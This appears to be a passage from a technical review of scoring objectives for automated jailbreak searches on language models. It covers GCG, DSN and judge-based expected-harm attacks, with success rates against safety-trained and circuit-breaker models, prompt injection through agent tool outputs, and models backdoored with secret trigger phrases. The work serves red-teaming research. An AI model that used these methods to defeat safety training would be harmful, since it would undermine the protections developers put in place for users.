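The last column roughly separates the effects of the two remedies. On Llama-3, the share of attacks that avoided a refusal rose from 54% to 76%, a factor of 1.4, while success among those attacks tripled, so most of the gain came from openings that lead to better answers. On Gemma-2, refusals became more common, so all of the gain came from such openings. The chosen openings were probably harder to elicit than the standard one but led to a harmful answer much more often. On Llama-3.1, the two effects were about equal.

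The size of the gain on Llama-3 also depends on what the search was allowed to change.

| What GCG could change | Standard opening | Chosen openings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens added to the request | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| 40 tokens added to the request | 16.4% | 70.0% |
| The whole prompt, 40 tokens long | 14.1% | 79.5% |

The 70.0% is for a search that accepted any of four openings, while the other two figures in that column are for a single opening. The abstract of Zhu and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 version reports a change from 14% to 80%, which matches the last row. That is a fair comparison of the two targets, but part of the 80% comes from letting the search write the whole prompt, which brought almost no improvement on Llama-3 with the standard opening.

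The same automatic judge helped choose the openings and then measured success, which could bias the results toward the new method. But on Llama-3, the gains were also large when measured with three other judges, and success rose from 5% to 78% in a test with AutoDAN, a different search method that writes the whole prompt. None of the answers contained seriously harmful information that wasn't already available online.

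Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models to avoid the standard opening, or to correct themselves after it, and that this training didn't carry over to other openings. If so, a low success rate with that opening may show only that the model has learned to handle it. Geisler and colleagues warn that tests with the standard target can greatly overestimate robustness, and expect developers to defend against this popular opening before others.

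### Accepting any of several openings

A search can also accept several openings, which relaxes the constraint further. It then needs one score for all of them, and there are two obvious candidates:

$$\log \sum_i p(o_i \mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \log p(o_i \mid x)$$

As with the exact strings earlier, they can rank prompts in opposite orders:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the two openings | 0.5 and 0.0001 | 0.02 and 0.02 |
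| Chance of getting either one | 50% | 4% |
| Log of the summed probabilities | −0.69 | −3.22 |
| Sum of the log-probabilities | −9.90 | −7.82 |

The log of the summed probabilities matches the aim of eliciting any one of the openings. An answer can begin in only one way, so the chance of getting either of two openings is the sum of their probabilities. Adding the log-probabilities instead gives the log of the product of the probabilities. That product is the chance of getting one opening in a first sample and the other in a second, which is more than is needed to elicit a single harmful answer.

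The gradients differ in the same way. For the log of the sum, the gradient is

$$\nabla \log \sum_i p(o_i \mid x) = \sum_i \frac{p(o_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(o_j \mid x)}\; \nabla \log p(o_i \mid x)$$

so each opening counts in proportion to its share of the total. After prompt A, the likely opening has a weight of 0.9998 and the unlikely one 0.0002. With the sum of logs, both have a weight of 1. Doubling the unlikely opening's probability to 0.0002 then raises the score by 0.69, as much as making the likely opening certain, although it hardly changes the chance of success.

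The log of the sum favors whichever opening is ahead early in the search, even if another would lead to harmful answers more often. Zhu and colleagues limit this risk by admitting only openings that, when supplied, do at least as well as a reference opening. They also exclude any opening that is the beginning of another. An answer that starts with "Here is a guide" also starts with "Here is", so adding the two probabilities would count it twice.

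The sum of logs suits a different problem, in which one piece of text has to work on several requests. Zou and colleagues add up the losses for their 25 requests this way. If the two probabilities in the table belonged to different requests, A would almost always fail on the second, and the sum of logs would penalize it heavily for that. A would still have the higher average success rate, so the sum of logs is the right choice only if the text has to work on every request.

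Targeting four openings instead of one clearly raised success only on Llama-3.1, from 45% to 60% with 20 added tokens and from 54% to 61% with 40. On the other three models, the results differed by less than 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Choosing a suitable opening mattered more than allowing several. These experiments compare the log of the sum only with single openings, so only the algebra supports preferring it to the sum of logs.

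## Scoring the target against a refusal, a baseline or a second model

A model that doesn't give the compliant opening often refuses instead, so a search might do better with a score that takes the refusal into account. A contrastive score does this by subtracting the log-probability of something unwanted, $r$, from that of the target, $t$:

$$C(x) = \log p(t \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x)$$

A score of 0 means that the two are equally likely, and 2.3 means that the target is ten times likelier. If both are single tokens after the same prompt, each log-probability is a logit minus the same log-sum-exp, which cancels:

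$$C(x) = \Bigl(z_t - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}\Bigr) - \Bigl(z_r - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}\Bigr) = z_t - z_r$$

For two longer strings, the log-sum-exp cancels only up to and including the first token where they differ, because after that the model is conditioned on different text.

The subtraction removes anything that affects both tokens equally. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss this for activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which parts matter. In their example, John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The log-probability of "Mary" rises if the model becomes more certain that the next word is a name, even if it can't tell which one, whereas the difference between the log-probabilities of "Mary" and "John" rises only if the model favors "Mary" over "John"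 more strongly. The difference also keeps its full gradient when the model is nearly certain, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than any other single measure.

### How the score can rise without the target

The gradient of $C$ is 1 for the target's logit, −1 for the refusal's and 0 for every other token's, so the score doesn't measure where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose a search starts from a prompt that gives the target a probability of 0.001 and the refusal 0.9, and it can move to either of two other prompts.

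| | Start | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the refusal | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.6 |
| Probability of everything else | 0.099 | 0.9989 | 0.1 |
| Log-probability of the target | −6.9 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Contrastive score | −6.8 | +2.3 | −0.7 |
| Difference of the two probabilities | −0.899 | 0.001 | −0.3 |

Prompt A has by far the highest contrastive score, but its target is no more likely than at the start. Nearly all the probability has gone to outputs that the score doesn't measure. Prompt B scores lower, even though it makes the target 300 times more likely.

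Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any change that damages a model indiscriminately can raise the difference in the same way. In the extreme case, a nonsense prompt might make 100,000 tokens equally likely. The target's probability would then be 0.00001, a hundred times lower than at the start, but the contrastive score would have risen from −6.8 to 0.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the difference of the two probabilities, partly because other tokens can absorb probability and make logits misleading. This difference always lies between −1 and 1, so a value near zero for prompt A shows that the target hasn't become likely. But the difference still ranks A above B, so it doesn't fix the problem for a search. The margin used for classifiers works better because it compares the target with the highest-scoring alternative.

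### Comparing with a refusal

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, keep the compliant opening as the target and add a penalty for refusals. They argue that refusals are easier to specify than harmful answers because they vary less. Their method, DSN, uses seven phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", and penalizes each one wherever it could begin in the response. With the sign reversed to make it a score, and for a single phrase at a single position, the objective is

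$$\log p(o \mid x) + \alpha \log\bigl(1 - p(r \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $o$ is the opening and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the refusal term. Subtracting $\log p(r \mid x)$ instead would give a reward with no upper limit. Lowering the refusal's probability from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 would add 9.2 to the score, as much as raising the target from 0.0001 to certainty. Under DSN's form, the same change adds only 0.0001. For a one-token refusal, the gradient with respect to its logit is proportional to the refusal's own probability, so the search pushes hard against a likely refusal and stops once the refusal is gone.

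DSN also gives the first tokens of the opening more weight, to counter the first-token failures described earlier. The weight falls from about 1 to 0.5 along the opening. In the printed formula, these weights multiply the token probabilities, so taking the logarithm turns them into an added constant, which can't affect the search. Presumably the code multiplies each token's loss by its weight instead.

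The table shows success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, as measured by two checks. One looks for refusal phrases in the answer. The other is the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to judge whether an answer does what the request asked.

| Model | No refusal phrase: GCG | No refusal phrase: DSN | HarmBench: GCG | HarmBench: DSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 24% | 38% | 53% | 64% |
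| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 63% | 59% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 69% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2-7B | 45% | 51% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 78% | 56% | 71% |

DSN does better throughout, by 3 to 21 points on HarmBench, and in a timing test it added less than 1% to the running time. Checking for refusal phrases and checking for harm with HarmBench often give different results. On Llama-3.1, at least 16% of GCG's answers contained no refusal phrase but were not harmful according to HarmBench. On Llama-2-13B, at least 29% contained a refusal phrase but were still harmful, perhaps often because the model added a disclaimer.

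It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from suppressing refusals. Zhou and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B, and DSN beat GCG at every value, including zero. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the refusal term and leaves only the extra weight on early tokens, so part of the gain comes from that weighting.

The gain on Gemma-2 is surprising, since Zhu and colleagues found that this model rarely refuses outright under GCG. DSN also penalizes refusal phrases at later positions, which may have prevented some answers from complying at first and then backing out. Errors by the judge may also have contributed to the gain. When Zhu and colleagues labeled answers by hand, they found that common automatic judges, including HarmBench's, could inflate a true success rate of about 10% on Gemma-2 to nearly 40%.

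Later results are less even. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used DSN as a baseline on five models, again with AdvBench requests and the HarmBench classifier. DSN succeeded on 64.8% of requests with Qwen2.5-7B, 54.4% with Llama-2-7B, 40.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, 17.7% with Llama-2-13B and 6.2% with Gemma-3-12B. It still beat GCG on the Qwen, Llama-3.1 and Gemma models, where GCG reached 46.4%, 30.0% and 0.8%. On Gemma-3, AutoDAN, which like GCG targets a compliant opening, did better than both, with 16.4%.

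Wu and colleagues attribute the drop on Llama-2-13B to differences in safety training. This explanation is hard to accept because elsewhere they treat the two Llama-2 models as having the same safety training. Zhou and colleagues reported 64% on the same 13B model, so a difference in set-up seems at least as likely. They also found that Llama-2 jailbreaks are very sensitive to formatting. After a software update added one space and changed the opening marker of the chat format, nearly 60% of their successful texts became much less effective.

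### Comparing with no prompt

A model may be likely to produce some strings whatever the prompt. To measure what the prompt contributed, a researcher can subtract the string's log-probability without it:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is an empty prompt or, if the search only adds text to a request, the request alone. The score is a baseline-corrected likelihood. If a prompt raises the probability of a string from 0.01 to 0.02, the score is 0.7. If another prompt raises the probability of a rare string from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$, the score is 18.4. The second prompt had a much larger effect, although its string is still 200 times less likely to appear than the first string.

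Subtracting the baseline doesn't change which prompt a search finds for a fixed string, because the baseline doesn't depend on $x$ and so shifts every prompt's score by the same amount. It matters when a researcher compares results across strings, or when the search also chooses the string. In the second case it favors rare strings, so the search can return a string whose score improved a lot but which the model will still never produce.

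An empty prompt can also be a poor baseline, because chat models rarely see one in training and some of the improvement may come from having any prompt at all. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on five models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully whenever a secret phrase followed a request. A score based on the model's probabilities ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one for about 20% of requests with nothing added, about 40% with another model's secret phrase and nearly 99% with the right one. The measured effect of the right phrase is therefore about 79 points compared with no phrase, but about 59 compared with an irrelevant phrase of the same kind.

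The correction doesn't penalize prompts that tell the model to repeat the string. These prompts usually get an excellent score because they make an otherwise unlikely string likely.

### Comparing with a second model

A comparison with another model can remove the repetition shortcut. Let $p_A$ be a fine-tuned model, one that developers have trained further for some purpose, and $p_B$ the base model they started from:

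$$D(x) = \log p_A(y \mid x) - \log p_B(y \mid x)$$

A request to repeat the string might give it a probability of 0.9 in both models and a score of 0. A prompt that triggers something learned in fine-tuning might give it a probability of 0.2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.0001 in the base model, for a score of 7.6. But a prompt that gives it 10^−8 in the fine-tuned model and 10^−12 in the base model scores 9.2, although both models would almost never produce the string.

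*Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids such cases by restricting the inputs. It compares the probabilities that two models give to a text itself, and considers only texts whose log-probability under one of the models lies in a chosen range. The range excludes random tokens, whose probability is too low, and endless repetition, whose probability is too high. *Model-diff* runs the comparison in both directions because the two models give high probabilities to different texts. For example, a model of computer code might give "i=i+1" a high probability, while a model of mathematics treats it as a false equation.

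Recent work often compares models on existing text instead of searching for inputs. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web pages and list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most at each position. They then count which tokens appear most often in these lists. A constant offset between the two models' logits at a position doesn't change the list, because it shifts every token equally.

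They tested this on a Llama model trained to hold and conceal 52 false beliefs about which answers AI training rewards, such as recipes that include chocolate. The frequent tokens, which included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. Spanish or multilingual text revealed another, about color words in Spanish answers, so the results depend on which inputs the researcher tries. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instead compares the models' internal activations on random text. Kocher and colleagues found that this works less well when developers mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data.

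Small changes in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens are useful evidence of what a model learned, but they may never affect its output. Kocher and colleagues describe a related method that exaggerates the difference between two models while generating text. If the relevant tokens start out too unlikely, the exaggeration needed to produce them can make the text incoherent.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to find differences that do affect the output. This is the average of $D$ over the tokens that one model would produce, so unlikely tokens count for little. The paper divides this divergence by the two models' combined uncertainty about the next token, to favor places where they disagree over places where neither is sure. In one example, the score picked out a position where one model writes a heading and the other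 uses bold text.

Xie and colleagues combine a second model with the contrast between harmful and harmless answers. For a harmful answer $h$ and a harmless one $r$, which the target model gave to the original request, the quantity their search raises is

$$\bigl[\log p_A(h \mid x) - \log p_A(r \mid x)\bigr] - \bigl[\log p_B(h \mid x) - \log p_B(r \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $p_A$ is the safety-trained target and $p_B$ a reference model, ideally the target before safety training. If a prompt is so odd that both models abandon the harmless answer, much of the effect cancels. Prompt A in the table earlier had a contrastive score of +2.3, but if the reference model gives the same two probabilities, the combined score is 0.

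The reference model seems to matter. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the full score led to at least one success in ten tries for 11 of 104 test requests (10.6%). Without the reference model, the rate was 0%, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the search pushing too hard against the harmless answer. This fits the failure described above, but the difference is only 11 requests.

They also compared the score with the loss on the harmful answer alone, using prompts for Vicuna-13B. A randomly chosen successful prompt had a better score than a failed one 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the loss. However, an attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase, which favors a score that directly penalizes harmless answers.

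### Comparing activations inside the model

The score can also come from a contrast between the model's own activations. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) gives the usual definition of a refusal direction as the model's average activations on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. A search can then try to reduce how far a prompt's activations lie along this direction, which requires no compliant opening or list of refusals. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* uses scores of this kind to look for jailbreaks.

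There is good evidence that the direction affects behavior. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), adding it to the activations made every model tested refuse harmless requests. But the direction is defined by comparing kinds of request rather than kinds of answer, so a search could lower the score by making the request look harmless or by changing the subject. The model would then answer without refusing, but the answer wouldn't be harmful.

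A single direction may not fully capture refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that directions found by optimization induced refusals slightly better than the difference of averages in most of the models it tested. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that training a model on varied refusals can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove only one. A low score along a single direction is therefore weak evidence that the model will comply.

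A contrast based on the model's internals can still beat one based on its outputs when the researcher has good examples of the behavior, as Graham and colleagues found with the hidden trigger in ContextBench.

### When the target needs its own term

A contrastive score is enough by itself if the target and the comparison cover nearly all possible outputs, as when a model can only answer yes or no. Lowering one then has to raise the other. It is also enough if the search can't change the comparison, as with a fixed baseline. Against a list of refusals or a second model, the search can usually gain by lowering the comparison alone, so the score needs an absolute term that rewards the target directly:

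$$\log p(t \mid x) + \lambda\, C(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ must be small enough for the first term to matter. In the table of prompts, B beats A only if $\lambda$ is below 1.9. With DSN's bounded penalty in place of $C$, B beats A at any weight up to 6.2, so the exact weight matters less. Xie and colleagues give the target model's terms extra weight, but this doesn't have the same effect, because it strengthens the push against the harmless answer just as much. A researcher can also set a minimum probability for the target and use the contrast only to choose among prompts that reach it.

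Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each log-probability separately in their own experiments, and the same check works during a search. If the contrastive score rises while the target's log-probability stays level or falls, the score needs an absolute term. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends also looking at probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which show where a token ranks and whether a change is specific to it. In a jailbreak search, this can conveniently be done at the first token of the response. The researcher adds up the probability of tokens that begin a compliant opening and, separately, of tokens that begin a refusal, then reads a few sampled responses if much of the probability lies elsewhere. Rerunning the search with the contrast's weight at zero, as Zhou and colleagues did, shows whether the contrast helps.

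## Scoring the whole response for harm

Compliant openings and refusals are particular strings, and their probabilities can change for reasons that have little to do with harm. A judge can instead read the model's whole response, whatever its wording, and the search can try to raise the average score that the judge gives. If $R(y)$ is the judge's score for a response $y$, between 0 and 1, the objective is

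$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[R(Y)] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

This objective is the expected utility in Baker and colleagues' formula, with the judge's score as the utility. Geisler and colleagues built their attacks on it, and *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) also replaces the fixed string with the judged probability that the response is unsafe.

### When the average score is a probability

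Suppose the judge is calibrated, meaning that the score it gives a response is the probability that the response is harmful. The objective then equals the probability that the prompt leads to a harmful response:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid y) = P(\text{harm} \mid x)$$

If 20% of the responses to a prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the prompt leads to a harmful response 22% of the time.

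Some judges score how harmful a response is, not how likely it is to be harmful, so averaging their scores gives the average severity instead of the probability of harm. Suppose every response to prompt A scores 0.4, while 35% of responses to prompt B score 1 and the rest score 0. A has the higher average, so the search would choose it. That is correct if 0.4 is the probability that a response is harmful. But if 0.4 means that a response is only partly useful, A never produces a seriously harmful response, while B does 35% of the time.

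*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) uses StrongREJECT, a judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful a response would be for the harmful purpose. Most responses that scored between 0.3 and 0.5 complied but were incomplete or irrelevant. Averaging such scores can reward a prompt for reliably producing useless answers. Converting each score to a yes or no before averaging avoids this, but gives the search less information.

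The judge also has to be calibrated on the responses that the search produces. A judge that is calibrated on an ordinary mix of responses may still be miscalibrated on these, because the search favors prompts whose responses the judge overrates.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

A search can estimate the gradient of this average from a few sampled responses. Geisler and colleagues have the judge compare each response with the original request, not with the altered prompt. Changing the prompt therefore changes only the probabilities of the responses, not their scores:

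$$\nabla_x J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_x\, p(y \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(Y)\,\nabla_x \log p(Y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The second step uses the fact that the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This gives REINFORCE, a 1992 method that reinforcement learning normally uses to change a model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes. The search samples some responses, scores them with the judge, and makes each one more likely in proportion to its score, without needing a gradient from the judge.

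With few samples this estimate is very noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every score reduces the noise without changing the average, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[b\,\nabla_x \log p(Y \mid x)\bigr] = b\,\nabla_x \sum_y p(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_x 1 = 0$$

The leave-one-out baseline for a response is the average score of the other responses in the same batch. It doesn't depend on the response being scored, so the proof still holds for independent samples. The search then raises the probability of responses that score above their baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

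The baseline cancels the whole gradient when all the scores are equal, so Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the baseline and divide by a slightly larger number. The table shows the weight of each of four responses.

| Judge's scores | No baseline | Leave-one-out | With their adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80, −0.27, −0.27, −0.27 | 0.80, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20 |
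| All 0 | All 0 | All 0 | All −0.025 |
| All 1 | All 1 | All 0 | All 0.225 |

When every response is harmless, the adjusted weights push the search away from all of them. This push contains no information about where harmful responses are, so the search could just as well move toward nonsense.

The score itself comes from the HarmBench classifier, which answers "yes" or "no". The reward compares the probability of the judge's most likely "yes" token with that of its most likely other token:

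$$R(y) = \sigma\bigl(\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{other}}\bigr) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{other}}}$$

The difference in parentheses is the judge's log-odds, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, the reward is 0.67. The reward exceeds 0.5 exactly when the judge's greedy answer is "yes", so it agrees with the test of success.

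### The fixed target as a special case

If the judge scored one fixed string $t$ as 1 and everything else as 0, the gradient of the objective would be $p(t \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(t \mid x)$. If $t$ had a probability of 10^−10, random sampling would almost never produce it, and the search would make no progress. A fixed-target search avoids this by always using $t$ as its sample, which gives the full gradient of the log-probability from the first step.

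This objective is a biased estimate of expected harm for two reasons. The search doesn't evaluate the model's actual responses, and it gives the opening a perfect score regardless of how the response continues, so a likely opening can still lead to a harmless answer.

Geisler and colleagues keep part of this bias on purpose, because a safety-trained model produces almost no harmful responses at the start of a search. They use up to four responses at each step:

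- a supplied response, usually the standard compliant opening and the model's own continuation of it
- one random sample
- the greedy response
- a harmful response from earlier in the search, once there is one

Only one of the four samples, the random one, comes from the distribution that the derivation assumes, and even that one is drawn at a lowered temperature. In a test on Llama 3 8B, GCG with the fixed opening succeeded on 35% of requests. Adding a random sample gave 36%, and then extending the opening to a full response gave 34%. Adding the earlier harmful response raised success to 56%, and adding the greedy response raised it to 73%. Nearly all of the gain came from samples that the derivation doesn't justify.

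In one run, the random sample happened to be harmful at step 7, and the search began to make that response more likely. By step 17 the greedy response was harmful too. After that, the standard opening became less likely again, so the search had relied on it at first and then shifted to something else.

### Success under the two objectives

Geisler and colleagues tested the objective on 200 HarmBench requests with two search methods, GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD adjusts continuous mixtures of tokens and converts them to text. The table shows how often the HarmBench classifier found the greedy response harmful.

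| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judged responses | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judged responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The judged objective did better in all ten comparisons, by 5 to 38 percentage points. In the GCG searches, the same classifier supplied the reward and measured success, which favors the judged objective. The PGD searches used a different judge for the reward and still improved, though by less on the two Llama models.

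They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defense that trains a model so that harmful output disrupts its internal activations. On all 200 requests, with the standard opening as the supplied response, success rose from 2% to 23%. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded, and the search started from the harmful answer which that attack had produced.

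A fairer comparison uses the openings that Zhu and colleagues' method chooses for each request, here chosen for the undefended model.

| Model | Fixed target, standard opening | Fixed target, chosen opening | Judged responses, standard opening supplied | Judged responses, chosen opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 70% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 14% | 23% | 48% |

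On the undefended model, a better opening alone helped almost as much as judging whole responses. It also takes less compute, so it is an attractive option when a suitable opening is available. On the defended model, neither change was enough alone, but the two together worked far better than either. The defended model's responses often broke down into repetition toward the end, so a response judged successful there may be less useful to an attacker than one from the undefended model.

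### Proposing changes and selecting among them

In each step, GCG uses the score's gradient to propose 512 single-token swaps, then uses the score itself to select one. Geisler and colleagues separated these two uses in an experiment on Llama 3 8B. They generated proposals at random, from the gradient of the fixed-opening objective, or from the gradient of the judged objective, and they selected among the proposals using either the fixed-opening objective or the judged one.

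The method of selecting candidates mattered more than the choice of gradient. Random proposals did worst under both selection methods, so the gradient carries some information, but random proposals with judged selection still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. The gradient of the fixed opening was sufficient when selection used the judged objective. The judged gradient did help when selection used the fixed opening.

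They suggest that 512 proposals are numerous and varied enough to usually include a good one, whichever gradient produced the list. A gradient is also only a rough guide to the effect of a change as large as a token swap, whereas selection measures that effect. With far fewer proposals, the gradient would probably matter more. The experiment somewhat overstates the role of selection within a step, because every run that used the judged objective at any stage also used it to choose the final prompt from the whole run.

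Selection doesn't judge new responses from each of the 512 prompts, which would cost far too much. It keeps the current responses and their weights $w_i$ and computes, for each altered prompt $x'$,

$$\sum_i w_i \log p(y_i \mid x')$$

An altered prompt's score therefore doesn't rise for harmful responses that aren't already in the set. The score can also rise without limit as a harmless response becomes less likely, as it can with an unbounded contrastive score. Sampling fresh responses at every step limits this problem, because a harmless response that has become very unlikely will rarely appear in the next set.

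Scores from different steps aren't strictly comparable, because the set changes and a prompt's score depends on which responses it was compared with. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their loss isn't strictly consistent for this reason, although the exact objective would be. To choose the final prompt, they add a large penalty to any prompt whose greedy response is harmless.

### Expected harm as a likelihood

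Maximizing expected harm and maximizing the likelihood of a harmful target look like rival objectives. Xu and colleagues show that they are closely related. Define a new distribution over responses, which weights each response's probability by its harm:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,R(y)}{J(x)}$$

The gradient of the logarithm of expected harm is then the average gradient of the log-likelihood over responses drawn from $\pi$. The proof takes two lines:

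$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_x \log J(x) &= \frac{\nabla_x J(x)}{J(x)} = \sum_y \frac{R(y)\,\nabla_x\, p(y \mid x)}{J(x)} \\
&= \sum_y \frac{p(y \mid x)\,R(y)}{J(x)}\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi}\bigl[\nabla_x \log p(Y \mid x)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a model refuses 98.9% of the time, gives harmful answer A 1% of the time and gives harmful answer B 0.1% of the time. If both answers score 1, then $\pi$ gives A a weight of 0.91 and B a weight of 0.09. The best small change to the prompt is the one that most increases this weighted average of the two log-probabilities. The rule for accepting any of several openings has the same form but uses a list of openings instead of all harmful responses. A fixed-target search puts all the weight on a single string.

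The weights are correct only for the current prompt. Changing the prompt changes $\pi$, so a search that keeps its old targets no longer optimizes expected harm.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for training a model on tasks with right and wrong answers. In that setting, the gradient of the log success rate equals the gradient of an attempt's log-probability, averaged over successful attempts only.

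The identity specifies which responses to use as targets, but they still have to be found by sampling. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, finding one takes 1,000 samples on average. Dividing by $J$ enlarges the gradient when harm is rare, but if no sample is harmful, there is nothing to average and the estimate stays at zero.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, calculate the size of this effect for the estimator in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which averages over the successes in $N$ samples, subtracts a baseline and returns zero if there are none. If the success rate is $p$, the estimate is on average only a fraction of the true gradient:

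$$1 - (1 - p)^{N-1}$$

With a success rate of 1%, a batch of 100 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one success. With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 9%, and a batch that does contain a success usually has only one, so the direction depends on that single response. A jailbreak search that draws one random sample per step is much less likely to see a success at any given step. If the rate of harmful responses stayed at 0.1%, the search would have only a 39% chance of seeing one in 500 steps.

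Xu and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from $\pi$ is hard when harm is rare. Their attack on agents still searches for a fixed string, inserted at sampled places in the model's own outputs, so its results don't test the identity directly. The results do include a comparison between GCG with a fixed target and GCG with the judged objective.

| Test | Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, judged responses | Xu and colleagues' attack |
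|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful agent tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.5% | 50.6% | 75.0% |
| Harmful agent tasks | Ministral-8B | 89.2% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's output | Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 47% | 49% |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's output | Ministral-8B | 31% | 38% | 40% |
| Steering a shopping agent to one product | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Steering a shopping agent to one product | Ministral-8B | 6.7% | 6.7% | 36.7% |

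The judged objective beat the fixed target in five of the six rows and tied in the other. It did worst on the shopping task, where only one product counts as a success and almost every sampled response would get no reward. Building the target by hand helped most on that task, which is consistent with rare rewards being the problem, though the attacks also differ in other ways.

### Changing only the scorer

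In most comparisons of attacks, both the score and the search method differ. Wu and colleagues tested their ECHO attack while changing only the score. ECHO edits the words of a request and keeps the highest-scoring versions for further editing. It uses no gradients, so almost anything can serve as the score.

Their own scorer, HarmSig, is a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads a response and predicts the average harmfulness score that three larger judge models would give it. They trained it on those averages for 29,744 responses to jailbreak attempts. The alternatives were a random number, the share of the request's content words that appear in the response, and the average log-probability of the opening "Sure, here is". The target model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, tested on 100 harmful requests.

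| Score | Average StrongREJECT score | Success according to HarmBench | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.062 | 1% | 74 |
| Words from the request | 0.099 | 2% | 74 |
| Compliant opening | 0.253 | 8% | 82 |
| Harmfulness of the response | 0.793 | 59% | 82 |

Word overlap is barely better than chance because a refusal can repeat the words of a request. The compliant opening is a useful but weak guide. Scoring the response more than triples the StrongREJECT score at the same running time, which is the most direct evidence that it helps a search.

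The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The opening was weak for its kind, because it left out the usual restatement of the request and wasn't chosen for the model. Wu and colleagues had also tuned how often ECHO makes each type of edit to maximize HarmSig scores, so the search suited that scorer better than the others.

HarmSig probably steers the search rather than only picking out the best of the roughly 900 responses it produces. A second experiment used HarmSig as the score but searched with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts worse prompts. The StrongREJECT score was only 0.161, even though the search kept the best response it had found, while a plain beam search reached 0.626. Simulated annealing with HarmSig also did worse than the full search did with the compliant opening as its score, so the choice of search method can matter as much as the choice of score.

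Results also vary between runs. A second run on the same 100 requests succeeded 67% of the time instead of 59%, and the StrongREJECT score over all 520 AdvBench requests was 0.685. These differences are small compared with the gap between the two scores, but they suggest that a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

The test covers one search method and one model from 2023. Wu and colleagues also tried the prompts they found for that model on GPT-5.4, without searching further. None of the top-ranked prompts succeeded according to HarmBench, and for 10% of requests at least one of the best 25 did. This result provides little evidence about the scorer, because the search didn't use GPT-5.4's responses.

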